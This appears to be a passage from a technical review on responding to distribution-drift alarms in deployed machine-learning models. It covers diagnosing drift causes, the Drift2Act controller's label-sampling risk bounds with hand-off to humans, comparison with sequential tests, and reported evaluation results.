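The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Leest and colleagues describe a model that predicts which customers will leave an online shop. An alarm goes off because younger users are visiting fewer pages. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have changed the mix of visitors for a few days, in which case the team should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, which calls for retraining. Or a faulty data feed may be losing records of visits, and retraining on its output would build the fault into the model. The drift statistic can be the same in all three cases, so engineers also need error logs, a record of recent software changes and a calendar of campaigns. In the search-query deployment, too, the deciding evidence was a change in the pipeline.

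Most detectors leave the operator to work out how to respond to an alarm. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticises several recent methods for detecting harmful shift, including WATCH and the method of Amoukou and colleagues, for not connecting their alarms to a response procedure.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, try to automate the choice when resources are limited. Their controller, Drift2Act, combines three signals: the MMD between recent and reference embeddings, the change in the model's uncertainty, and the change in how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. It uses these to estimate the probabilities of no drift, a shift in the inputs, a change in their meaning, and drift confined to a subgroup.

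The controller then requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper confidence bound on the current risk. If the bound is below the operator's limit, the model keeps running and the controller may make simple corrections, such as adjusting the model's stated probabilities. If the bound is above the limit, the model stops deciding alone and passes cases to people, while the controller evaluates whether to restore an earlier version or retrain. The controller has a fixed limit on the total number of labels it can request, and it must wait between retrainings.

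The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas lets a model run until there is strong evidence that its risk is too high, whereas Drift2Act lets it run only while there is strong evidence that its risk is acceptable. Drift2Act's rule is safer but can take a healthy model out of service when labels are scarce. If 4 of 50 sampled predictions are wrong, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 17 per cent, so a model with a limit of 15 per cent would have to hand over its cases. With 8 errors in 100, the bound is 14 per cent and the model could continue. Bounds that remain valid over repeated checks are wider than these.

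Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tissue images from different hospitals, pictures in different styles, and a simulated stream, with delayed labels and a penalty for each intervention. It kept the time above the risk limit close to zero with a moderate total penalty, and did better than alarms alone, constant adaptation or scheduled retraining. The guarantee holds only if the labelled cases are a random sample of the recent window, so labelling only the cases that look suspicious would break it. Labels that take months to arrive would also undermine it in practice, because the bound would describe a window that ended long before the decision.
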